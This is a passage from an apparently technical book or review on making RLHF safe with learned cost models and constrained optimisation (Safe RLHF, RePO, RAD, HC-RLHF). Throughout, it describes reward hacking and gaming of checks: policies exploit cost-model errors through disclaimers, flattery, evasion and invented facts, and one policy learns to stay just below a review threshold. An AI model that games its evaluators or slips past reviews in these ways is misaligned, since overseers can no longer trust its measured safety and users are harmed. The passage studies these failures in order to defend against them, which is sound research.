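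After fine-tuning, the predictor caught 98.0 per cent of violations, and 89.8 per cent of its flags were correct. It therefore overstated the violation rate by about 9 per cent (0.980/0.898 = 1.09). In some tasks the resulting policies were safer than those trained on the true cost, which Lou and colleagues attribute to false alarms about risky but permitted actions. Without fine-tuning, the predictor caught only 86.6 per cent of violations, and 87.4 per cent of its flags were correct. Its measured rate would still have been within 1 per cent of the true one, because the missed violations and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

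Worse predictions led to more violations. In a grid filled with lava except for one winding path, policies trained with the full predictor broke the rule 3.2 times per episode. When Lou and colleagues removed the model that condensed the instructions, predictions got much worse and violations rose to 6.8 per episode. They could count these violations because the software records every step onto lava.

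## How training exploits errors in the cost

With a fixed policy, errors in individual cost estimates can cancel out in the average. Training makes this less likely because it moves the policy towards replies with high reward and low estimated cost. Some of those replies are harmless, but others are there because the cost model underestimates their cost. A cost model that was accurate on its test data can therefore be badly wrong about the trained policy's replies.

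### The lowest of ten estimates

Suppose the support app can answer in ten styles, each with a true cost of 0.10. The cost model's estimate for each style is unbiased but has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the app used all ten styles equally, its measured cost would be about 0.10, which is right. But the lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value:

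$$0.10-1.54\times 0.05\approx 0.023$$

Suppose a policy can choose among ten styles, each with a true cost of 0.10, which is twice the permitted limit of 0.05. If the estimates of these costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, at least one estimate falls below the limit 82 per cent of the time. A policy that uses only the style with the lowest estimate will then usually seem to meet the limit easily. With 100 styles, the lowest estimate would average less than zero.

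Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average, even when no single estimate is biased. With costs, they choose the lowest estimate, and the true cost is higher on average. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem because it covers all ten styles, whose errors average zero.

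The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but only slowly. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations (corrected from 0.22).

They correct for this by moving each estimate towards the cost they would have expected before making it. Suppose the true costs of styles average 0.10 and vary about as much as the estimates err. An estimate of 0.02 then becomes 0.06, halfway between the two, which is over the limit. To do this, the designer has to know roughly how large the errors are and the typical cost of a style.

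### A bound on the hidden cost

The same reasoning applies to any number of replies. Let C be the true cost, Ĉ the learned cost, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, which wrote the replies that raters labelled. If the trained policy π meets the limit on the learned cost, then

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[C-\hat C]\;\le\; d+\mathbb{E}_\pi[C-\hat C]$$

The last term is the average underestimation on the trained policy's replies. The designer has tested the cost model only on the reference policy's replies, but can relate the two by weighting each reply by $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the factor by which training changed its probability. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

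$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C-\hat C]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[w\,(C-\hat C)\bigr]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(C-\hat C)^2\bigr]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's replies. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over those replies. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows quickly if the trained policy favours replies that were rare under the reference policy. The bound assumes that the trained policy never sends a reply that the reference policy could not have sent.

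If ε is 0.02 and the square root of 1 + χ² is 5, the hidden cost is at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. With a limit of 0.05, the true cost could be as high as 0.15. The hidden cost can reach 0.10. Suppose the cost model is right about 96 per cent of the reference policy's replies and underestimates the other 4 per cent by 0.10, so its root-mean-square error is 0.02. If training leads the policy to send only replies from that 4 per cent, w is 25 for each of them, the factor is 5, and the hidden cost is 0.10.

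The bound is often looser than this. In the ten-style example, it allows a hidden cost of up to 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16, while the actual average is 0.077.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a similar result for rewards in *Correlated Proxies*. If a learned reward has correlation r with the true reward under the original policy, the true reward is certain to rise only if the learned reward rises by more than $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ standard deviations. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a policy with χ² = 24 needs a gain of more than 2.1 standard deviations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), finding out when it is safe to optimise a learned score is still among the field's most important open problems.

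### Accurate models with bad policies

Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a 2025 conference paper he wrote with five co-authors on how badly a policy can perform when training exploits errors in a learned reward. They assume that the reward model has a small average error on its training distribution, and that the policy is optimal for the learned reward. They measure the policy's regret, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best possible. They call a training distribution safe only if every reward model with a small enough error leads to low regret.

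Any training distribution that covers every possible action is safe if the reward model's permitted average error is small enough. How small it must be depends on the probability of the rarest action, which is tiny for a language model because it has an enormous number of possible replies. If the designer fixes the permitted error in advance, the distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy's actions are rare enough in the data, because the reward model can be badly wrong about those actions with almost no effect on its average error. If many bad policies behave in completely different ways, no training distribution can cover them all well enough, so none is safe.

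Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers rarely occur in training data, so a reward model could score them highly and still pass its tests. RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The paper adds that this penalty doesn't guarantee low regret if, for every prompt, there is some bad reply that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

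These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can still do well on tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Lukas says deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

The theorems are about rewards, but part of the argument applies to costs. For any fixed λ, the policy maximises R − λĈ, which is a learned reward whose errors are λ times as large as those of the cost. But high regret on this combination need not mean more violations, since the policy could also be earning too little reward.

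Training pushes the policy to exploit errors in the cost less strongly than errors in a reward. The policy always tries to increase the reward, but it has no reason to push the measured cost far below the limit, because the penalty weight λ falls once the policy meets that limit. But a harmful reply doesn't need an exceptionally good cost score to be reinforced. If the cost model rates it as harmless and it earns more engagement than an honest reply, the policy will move towards it even if the reward model is perfect.

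### Harmful replies that pass the filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this combination of errors in a simpler setting. A chatbot writes N candidate replies, a learned safety model removes those it considers unsafe, and the chatbot sends the remaining reply with the highest learned reward. This process involves no training, but like training, it favours replies that score high on the learned reward and pass the safety model.

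Suppose 1 per cent of candidate replies are harmful, pass the safety model and earn more reward than any harmless reply. With one candidate, the chatbot sends a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time. With 100 candidates it does so 63 per cent of the time, and with 500 it does so 99 per cent of the time, even though the safety model's error rate per candidate stays the same.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful reply approaches 1 whenever the harmful replies that pass are sufficiently more common than harmless ones at the highest rewards. This can happen even if both models have tiny average errors. In their language-model experiments, violations increased with N because harmful replies became more likely to outrank every harmless candidate.

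A designer therefore needs to know whether the violations that the cost model misses are also the ones that earn high reward. In the support app they may well be, since flattery passes an ordinary safety check and lonely users respond to it.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers first measured the effect with rewards. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a better model, which stood in for the true reward. Most later experiments also use a stand-in. In one by Laidlaw and colleagues, a chatbot scored 16.37 on the stand-in model before training. Training it on a less robust reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy, reduced that score to 9.16.

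More recent experiments show a milder failure. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on two reward models that ranked about 80 per cent of test pairs correctly. They used the average score of two larger models as the true reward. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the increase in the learned reward was not matched by an increase in the true reward. The true reward stopped rising but hardly fell.

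In one run, 7 per cent of the gain was unsupported after 50 training steps and 39 per cent after 600. A designer who tested the policy early and assumed that later gains would be equally real would have overestimated the later improvement.

The two reward models had similar accuracy but made different errors, so the policies trained on them developed different faults. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. In 97 to 100 per cent of tests, policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and companies, compared with 83 and 95 per cent before reward training. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence. Policies trained on it failed to answer 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

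Neither reward model penalised replies that adopted a user's wrong answer, although the true reward did. Even so, the policies' tendency to adopt wrong answers barely changed. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that training pushes a policy towards errors that the reward model rewards, while errors that it merely fails to penalise persist. This is less reassuring when the cost is separate from the reward, because an engagement reward may favour a violation that the cost model fails to penalise.

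None of these experiments had a cost limit. Among experiments that did, the clearest evidence comes from the robot tests by Li and colleagues, where the true cost exceeded the limit. But their cost model also inaccurately estimated the sizes of accidents, so the result doesn't show how much of the excess came from training's search for behaviour whose cost the model underestimated.

### Disclaimers, warm words and avoided subjects

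An association that is correct in the labelled data can become an error once the policy exploits it. Suppose raters label 1,000 of the support app's replies. Of the 200 that include a disclaimer such as "I'm not a therapist", 4 are harmful, compared with 96 of the 800 without one. If a cost model uses only this feature, it correctly assigns a cost of 0.02 to replies with a disclaimer and 0.12 to the others.

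The policy can then add a disclaimer to every reply and change nothing else. The measured cost falls from 0.10 to 0.02, while the true cost stays at 0.10. Replies with disclaimers had been safer only because the app happened to add them to harmless advice.

Some evidence suggests that reward models make this mistake. Wang, Du and colleagues compared replies of nearly equal true reward and found that disclaimers were among the features that appeared mainly in the replies a learned reward model overrated. Disclaimers were probably a small part of the problem, since formatting alone accounted for 35 per cent of the unsupported reward in one of the four combinations of policy and reward model.

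Warm wording could lower a cost in the same way, for example if a reply begins with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and then encourages the user to stop taking medication. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the closest documented case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy kept apologising, which raised its scores, until training collapsed. This shows that a policy can exploit polite wording, but not that such wording has caused a cost model to miss harmful advice.

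The app could also lower its cost by avoiding the user's subject. If its cost model assigns higher costs to alarming words, as Pandit and colleagues found with Safe RLHF's, a question about the weekend will receive a lower cost than a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Training can produce this kind of evasion, as it did in the policies that stopped answering factual questions, though the cause there was a reward. Raters might mistake evasion in an emotional conversation for tact.

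### Staying close to the reference policy

The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w over the trained policy's replies. With this penalty, the chatbot trained by Laidlaw and colleagues reached a true reward of 16.81 instead of falling to 9.16. A penalty based on χ² gave a slightly higher reward of 16.94.

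The choice of divergence measure matters more for rare replies. Suppose one in 2,500 of the reference policy's replies is of a harmful kind with a true cost of 1 and a learned cost of 0, and the cost model is right about all other replies. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.02. If the trained policy sends these harmful replies 20 per cent of the time, the hidden cost is 0.20, but the KL divergence is only about 1.1. With a penalty weight of 0.005, which Wang, Du and colleagues used, the KL penalty would reduce the policy's reward by about 0.005. The χ² divergence is almost 100, so a χ² penalty with the same weight would reduce it by about 0.5.

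Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a general version of this difference. If the range of the reward divided by the weight of the penalty is 10, a KL penalty allows the best policy to make a reply up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely. A combined χ² and KL penalty limits the increase to roughly 11 times. With the combined penalty, they can also guarantee a policy nearly as good as any other that the training data cover well. They assume that human preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward, so a bias that all raters share would invalidate the guarantee.

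A policy can improve while staying close to the reference policy. If half the reference policy's replies to every prompt are harmless, a policy that sends only those has 1 + χ² = 2, which increases the possible hidden cost by a factor of 1.4. But if only one reply in 100 is harmless, the factor is 10, so the penalty is most restrictive where the reference policy is worst.

Penalising changes in a model's individual responses can also fail over long conversations. In a diabetes simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a reward that gave too much weight to the price of insulin. The policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the individual doses did not improve on the original policy's true reward, but penalising changes in both the doses and the states that patients reached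 did.

A support app could cause a similar drift by making each message slightly more likely to invite another conversation. Engineers could penalise the resulting change in users' lives only if the app's state recorded it.

### Several cost models and a pessimistic score

Another remedy is to train several cost models and use the highest of their estimates. With four models whose errors are independent, the lowest of the ten styles' resulting costs averages about 0.10, which is correct, and the chance that some style appears to meet the 0.05 limit falls from 82 per cent to less than 1 per cent. However, this method overestimates the cost of ordinary replies. A style with a true cost of 0.10 gets an average score of 0.15, so the app would withhold many replies that are within the limit.

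The calculation assumes that the four models' errors are independent. If the models share half of their error variance, at least one style appears to meet the limit about 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are identical, using four models is no better than using one.

In practice, the errors overlap. Wang, Du and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which reward models with the same pretraining (the initial training on general text) made correlated errors. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from ensembles as partial. Using models with different pretraining would help with some errors. The two reward models in the experiment on invented facts disagreed about confident detail, so a pessimistic combination would probably have discouraged it. But both failed to penalise replies that adopted a user's wrong answer, so combining them would not have helped with that error.

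A designer can also use a pessimistic estimate of the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average with an upper confidence bound, and inflates the bound further because training compares many candidate policies, which causes the optimizer's curse. This is a sensible correction for chance variation, but the method relies on a cost model trained on raters' comparisons. If the raters consistently mistake warmth for safety, the inflated bound can still be too low.

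### Fresh labels for the current policy

Raters can also label the current policy's replies after each round of training, and engineers can then retrain the cost model on those labels. In the disclaimer example, one round would expose the error. Every reply would now have a disclaimer, but raters would still find 100 harmful replies in 1,000, so the retrained cost model could no longer use the disclaimer as a sign of safety.

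Collecting new labels also resets the policy's divergence from the data used to train the cost model. Suppose each of three rounds concentrates the policy on a quarter of the replies it sent before. Without new labels, the policy ends up with one sixty-fourth of the original replies, and a cost model with an error of 0.02 can miss a cost of 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. With new labels before each round, the factor is 2 instead of 8, so the missed cost is at most 0.04. This assumes that each new cost model is as accurate as the first, which becomes harder to achieve as the remaining violations get subtler.

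Safe RLHF, like PbCRL, collects new labels as the policy changes. Dai and colleagues reported a large fall in harmful replies, which is good evidence for this approach because it was measured by crowdworkers' judgements rather than the learned score. But the experiment did not include a chatbot trained for three rounds without new labels for comparison. Repeated rounds also have diminishing returns, according to a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues that *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites.

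Engineers can instead check individual replies throughout training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the learned reward with the true one for a share of replies and subtracted a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so checking ten times as often meant making each penalty a tenth as large. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. When the share of checked replies rose from 2 to 20 per cent, a separate judge preferred the policy's replies about 4 percentage points more often.

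Checking only suspicious replies was no more efficient than checking at random. Slightly more replies than expected also fell just below the threshold that triggered a targeted check, a first sign that the policy was learning to avoid checks. A clinic that reviews only conversations above a certain cost could have the same problem if it uses the reviews in training.

These checks took little effort because another model supplied the true reward. The policy wrote about 307,000 replies during training. If clinicians spent a minute on each reply, they would need more than 1,000 hours to check 20 per cent of them and about 100 hours to check 2 per cent.

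More labels don't help with violations that every rater misses. Suppose 2 per cent of the reference policy's replies are flattering and harmful, every rater calls them safe, and they earn the most reward. Every model in an ensemble trained on these labels will score such replies as harmless, and raters in the next round will call them safe too. Training can then shift the policy until all its replies are of this kind, with a measured cost of 0 and a true cost of 1.

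Of these remedies, only staying close to the reference policy would limit this harm, because the penalty for moving away from that policy doesn't depend on the labels. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound under which keeping 1 + χ² at or below 4 would cap flattery at about 26 per cent of replies, which is still more than five times the 5 per cent limit.

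## What a satisfied constraint promises

Even if training ends with the cost under its limit and the cost model's scores are right, most methods ensure only that the cost is low on average. It may still be high in some replies, in the worst few per cent of cases, or for some people or groups.

Safe RLHF's cost model gives harmless replies negative scores, which can offset a harmful reply's positive score. If 99 of 100 single-reply conversations have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, so the policy meets a limit of zero.

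| Promise | What has to stay at or under zero | Value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | The mean cost | −0.49 | Yes |
| In every reply | The highest cost | 50 | No |
| In the worst 10 per cent | The mean of the ten highest costs | 4.1 | No |
| For every person | Each user's own mean | 1.55 for one user | No |

The harmful conversation's cost could be as high as 99 before the average reached the limit. A limit on every reply implies the other three guarantees, including the limit on the average, which implies none of the others.

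### The goal and the target in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues state their goal as a limit on every reply. The chatbot should earn as much reward as possible, subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every message x and every reply y that it might give. They then note that guaranteeing this for all possible replies is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, and train on a substitute:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+\Delta\le 0$$

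The margin Δ is the setting that lets engineers require a lower average, and Dai and colleagues introduce it to control the probability of harmful replies. It controls that probability only loosely. If no reply scores below −B, and p is the share of replies with a positive cost, the average is at least −B(1 − p). The constraint then guarantees only that

$$p\le 1-\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

If the lowest score is −10 and engineers require an average of −5, up to half the replies could be harmful.

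The policy can also learn to exploit this offsetting during training. Lowering a harmless reply's cost from −1 to −2 earns it the same credit, λ, as lowering a harmful reply's cost from 50 to 49, and may be much easier. Suppose the support app learns to add a reassuring phrase that lowers each harmless conversation's cost to −1.5. A second conversation can then reach +50 without violating the constraint, because the total is 98 × (−1.5) + 2 × 50 = −47. The harm has doubled, but λ does not rise because the total is still below zero.

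### Counting only the harmful side

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\{C\}^+=\max(C,0)$$

This quantity is never negative, so its average can be zero only if practically every reply has a cost of zero or less. In the example it averages 0.5, so the penalty keeps rising. RePO trains on harmless replies purely for helpfulness, but for harmful ones it weighs the reward against λ times the cost.

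RePO's λ can only rise, because the average of {C}⁺ can't fall below its target of zero. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier settles at the right exchange rate between reward and cost, but that theory requires some policy to be strictly below the limit, and no policy can be here. Peng and colleagues cap λ to keep training stable, at 15 in one experiment and 80 in another. With a cap, the theoretical objective can still favor a slightly harmful reply. When λ is 15, a reply with a cost of 0.1 does at least as well as the best harmless one if its reward is at least 1.5 higher. A chatbot that picks its words at random also gives almost every possible reply some chance, so satisfying the constraint on "every reply" is more a goal that training approaches than one it reaches.

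Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which the chatbot Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Safe RLHF's constraint was already satisfied on these prompts, so it did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies. This is direct evidence that compensation happens with a real cost model.

They then compared finished chatbots, using the cost model to judge replies to Safe RLHF's test prompts and GPT-4o to judge replies to about 500 prompts from five collections.

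| Chatbot | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Alpaca's average cost was 12.5 below the limit, but about one reply in eleven exceeded it. RePO did better according to both judges and was also more helpful according to the reward model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rectifying. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used a chatbot that Dai and colleagues had published, and for Llama they used different learning rates for the two methods. RePO also achieved a lower average cost, so part of its advantage may come from stronger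 training against costs in general.

The two judges' figures differ mostly because the prompts differed. On 100 of Safe RLHF's test prompts, GPT-4o rated 94 per cent of the RePO-trained Alpaca's replies safe, close to the cost model's figure. GPT-4o rated only 49 per cent of its replies safe on prompts about physical safety, such as a request to explain why holding soda in the mouth removes plaque.

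A limit on every reply also depends more heavily on each individual score than a limit on the average, where false alarms and missed violations can partly cancel. RePO penalises the policy for every false alarm but not for missed violations. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model heavily penalises harmless replies that contain words such as "dangerous" or "unethical", so a policy trained with RePO on such a model would have to avoid such replies. They rejected a limit on every reply for their own method because training would then depend mainly on the worst single score, which they call brittle.

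The "certifiable" method also ignores negative values, but only after averaging. The penalty is a fixed λ times max(E[C] − d, 0). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 100, the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit d by at most 0.01, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. This guarantee applies only to the average. Although costs can't be negative, many replies with a cost of 0.01 can still offset one with a cost of 0.9.

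Under Safe RLHF's loss, a reply with a score of C has a probability σ(C) of being labelled "harmful". A reply that scores −0.1 therefore meets RePO's limit of zero, even though it has an estimated 48 per cent chance of being labelled harmful. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, a designer would have to set the limit for each reply at about −2.9.

### The worst few per cent

Insurers and banks often care less about the average loss than about the worst losses. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of cases. If Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of conversations stays at or below, then

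$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(q)\,dq$$

With α = 0.9, the CVaR is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. In the example it is (50 − 9)/10 = 4.1, so a limit of zero on the CVaR would rule out the policy that is acceptable under a limit on the overall average.

Harmless conversations can still compensate for a harmful one inside the tail. If the harmful conversation had a cost of 8 instead of 50, the worst tenth would average (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1 and pass. Rare harms can go undetected in the same way. If one conversation in 10,000 costs 50 and the rest cost −1, the worst tenth averages −0.95, and the CVaR turns positive only when the designer averages over roughly the worst 0.5% or less. In a test set of 4,000 conversations, that is about 20 conversations at most, and there is only a one-in-three chance that the set includes a harmful one.

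*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* proposes a more ambitious method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which one can check by sorting each policy's costs from lowest to highest and comparing them rank by rank. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at every rank, then its costs exceed any given level no more often than the reference policy's do, and their average and CVaR are no higher either.

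Two policies often can't be ranked this way, because each is better at some ranks. RAD therefore adds up the improvements and requires the sum to reach a target κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\bigr)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weight w(q) lets the designer choose which part of the distribution matters. The sum is related to the average when the weights are equal, and to the CVaR when all the weight is on the top tenth. Training uses a smoothed version of the sum, borrowed from the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another, to determine how to change the policy.

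The plus sign outside the brackets sets negative differences to zero, so ranks at which the new policy is worse don't count against it. Suppose all 100 of the reference policy's conversations cost 0, while 99 of the new policy's cost −12 and one costs 500. The sum is 11.9 with equal weights and 10.8 with all the weight on the worst tenth, so both meet RAD's target of 10. But the average cost of the worst tenth has risen from 0 to 39.2. Reducing the 500 to 400 would not change either sum.

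The paper's theorem guarantees that the weighted cost falls by at least κ minus the reversed sum, which is a sum over the ranks at which the new policy is worse. It guarantees the full reduction of κ only if the reversed sum is zero. According to the paper, the reversed sum typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't force it to. A designer who wanted dominance itself would limit the reversed sum.

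RAD's experiments used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs for each choice of weights. The cost model used to train the chatbots also classified their replies as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini compared the chatbots on HarmBench, a public set of prompts that are meant to provoke harmful replies and were not used in training.

| Chatbot | Safe, by the cost model | Against Safe RLHF on HarmBench: wins, ties, losses |
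|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| RAD, only the 90th percentile | 88% | 40%, 29%, 32% |
| RAD, only the worst tenth | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| RAD, weights that rise exponentially | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% |

Weighting the whole tail helped a little, and equal weights made no clear difference. The version trained on the worst tenth had a better tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as expected when the other nine-tenths of the distribution has no weight. A support app trained this way might avoid disasters but become slightly more hurtful in everyday use. The designer could limit both the average cost and the tail cost.

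A misplaced zero affects RAD's target less than it would a fixed limit, because RAD compares scores with those of a reference policy, and adding the same constant to every score leaves that comparison unchanged. But the target is only relative to the reference policy, and the cost model classified just 55 per cent of that policy's replies as safe.

### Who bears the cost

The average, the CVaR and dominance all pool conversations from different people. Suppose 100 users have ten conversations each, and ten of the 1,000 conversations have a cost of +1 while the rest have a cost of −1. The overall average is −0.98 and the worst tenth of conversations averages −0.8, whether ten users have one bad conversation each or one user has all ten. But the average for each affected user is −0.8 in the first case and +1 in the second.

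Separate limits for groups would protect a group that bears most of the harm, but not an individual within it. A limit for each person is harder to enforce, because estimating one user's average harm takes many conversations, and by then the harm has happened. A limit on every reply can't replace a per-person limit when harm accumulates across replies that each look harmless, such as 200 flattering messages.

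### A test that can say no

All these methods estimate costs from a limited number of replies, so a policy can meet its limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The designer chooses a limit τ and a tolerated failure probability δ, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
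2. Train a candidate chatbot under a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus K times the standard deviation of the costs must not exceed τ.
3. Let the candidate answer the test prompts, score its replies with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or below τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

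The bound in step 3 comes from Student's t-test. With n test replies, an average score of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of s,

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

For δ = 0.1 and a large test set, t is about 1.28. Suppose the limit is zero, the standard deviation is 10 and 4,000 replies average −0.3. The bound is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the candidate passes. With only 400 test replies and the same average, the bound would be +0.34 and the procedure would return nothing. (As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever τ is. This is presumably a slip, and subtracting τ from each score fixes it.)

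The pessimism in step 2 makes a pass more likely. K is larger when the batches or the test set are smaller. Its formula also includes extra factors of 4 and 2 because training compares many candidates on the same data, and these values worked well in practice. With batches of 128 replies and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, so a policy whose costs have a standard deviation of 5 needs an average cost of −2.5 or lower to meet a limit of zero.

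By the theorem, the procedure has a probability of at most δ of releasing a chatbot whose true average is above the limit. The procedure releases a chatbot only if the bound is at or below the limit. For a chatbot over the limit to be released, its true average must therefore exceed the bound. This happens with a probability of at most δ, as long as the test prompts played no part in training or choosing the candidate. The guarantee holds however badly the training in step 2 goes.

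In the main test of the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, at δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. None of the 30 resulting chatbots exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, this would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result supports the theorem. But the 30 training sets were resamples of the same data, so the runs are less informative than independent ones. Every candidate also passed its test, so there was no case in which the procedure rejected a bad one.

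A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts:

| Limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within the limit? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF within the limit? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each limit had only one trial, which the paper calls insufficient for estimating a failure rate. The pattern is plausible, since Safe RLHF aims at the limit and HC-RLHF aims below it. The extra margin didn't make the chatbot less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times.

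### What the theorem covers

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so many harmless conversations can still offset a very harmful one. The policy with 99 conversations at −1 and one at +50 has a standard deviation of about 5.1. With 4,000 test replies, the upper bound on its average cost is about −0.39, which is below zero, so HC-RLHF would release it. The pessimistic constraint would probably have pushed training further, because −0.49 + 0.5 × 5.1 is above zero, but the theorem depends only on the final test.

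The theorem also doesn't guarantee that 90 per cent of released chatbots are within the limit. Suppose 100 clinics each train a candidate that is just over the limit. About 90 receive "No Solution Found", which counts as safe under the theorem, and about ten receive a chatbot. All ten chatbots are over the limit, and the theorem still holds. A clinic that keeps trying also weakens the guarantee. If it tests ten such candidates, each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent.

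The t-test assumes that the average of the test scores is normally distributed, which fails if a few replies account for most of the cost. Suppose one reply in 4,000 costs 6,000 and the rest cost −1. The true average is about +0.5, but 37 per cent of test sets of 4,000 contain no such reply, and the policy then passes easily. The paper offers an alternative that needs no normal distribution, only a known range for the costs. If they lie between 0 and 1, the margin is

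$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2.30}{8000}}\approx 0.017$$

so a policy with a measured average of 0.033 or less would pass at a limit of 0.05. In practice learned scores seldom reach anything like 6,000. That makes the t-test more trustworthy as a statement about the scores, but it may only mean that the cost model understates disasters, as Li and colleagues found with robots.

For emotional and ethical violations, the most important restriction is that the theorem bounds the cost model's average output, not the true average cost. If the model understates a candidate's costs by 0.08 on average, a chatbot certified at 0.05 may have a true average cost of 0.13. Increasing the test set from 4,000 replies to four million would shrink the margin from 0.017 to 0.0005 but would not reduce the 0.08 error. New prompts don't help either, because the same model scores them. HC-RLHF's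 cost model also has no fixed zero because it was trained only on rankings, so an arbitrary constant in the scores can decide whether a candidate passes.

The theorem also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt after release as before. The paper warns that harmful prompts may become more common and that people may rephrase them to escape detection. Suppose the support app's average cost is 0.15 for vulnerable users and 0.02 for the others. If 20 per cent of users are vulnerable, the overall average is 0.046, within a limit of 0.05. If the share rises to 30 per cent, the average is 0.059, although the app hasn't changed. An app that makes its users more dependent could itself cause such a shift.

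In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also treat the cost model as fixed and claim only a limit on the average cost. They leave the language model unchanged and choose among its candidate replies by reward minus λ times cost. Because the average cost can only fall as λ rises, they can find the right λ by repeatedly halving a range, using a small set of calibration prompts. They warn that these prompts may differ from those that users send.

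### The case for such guarantees

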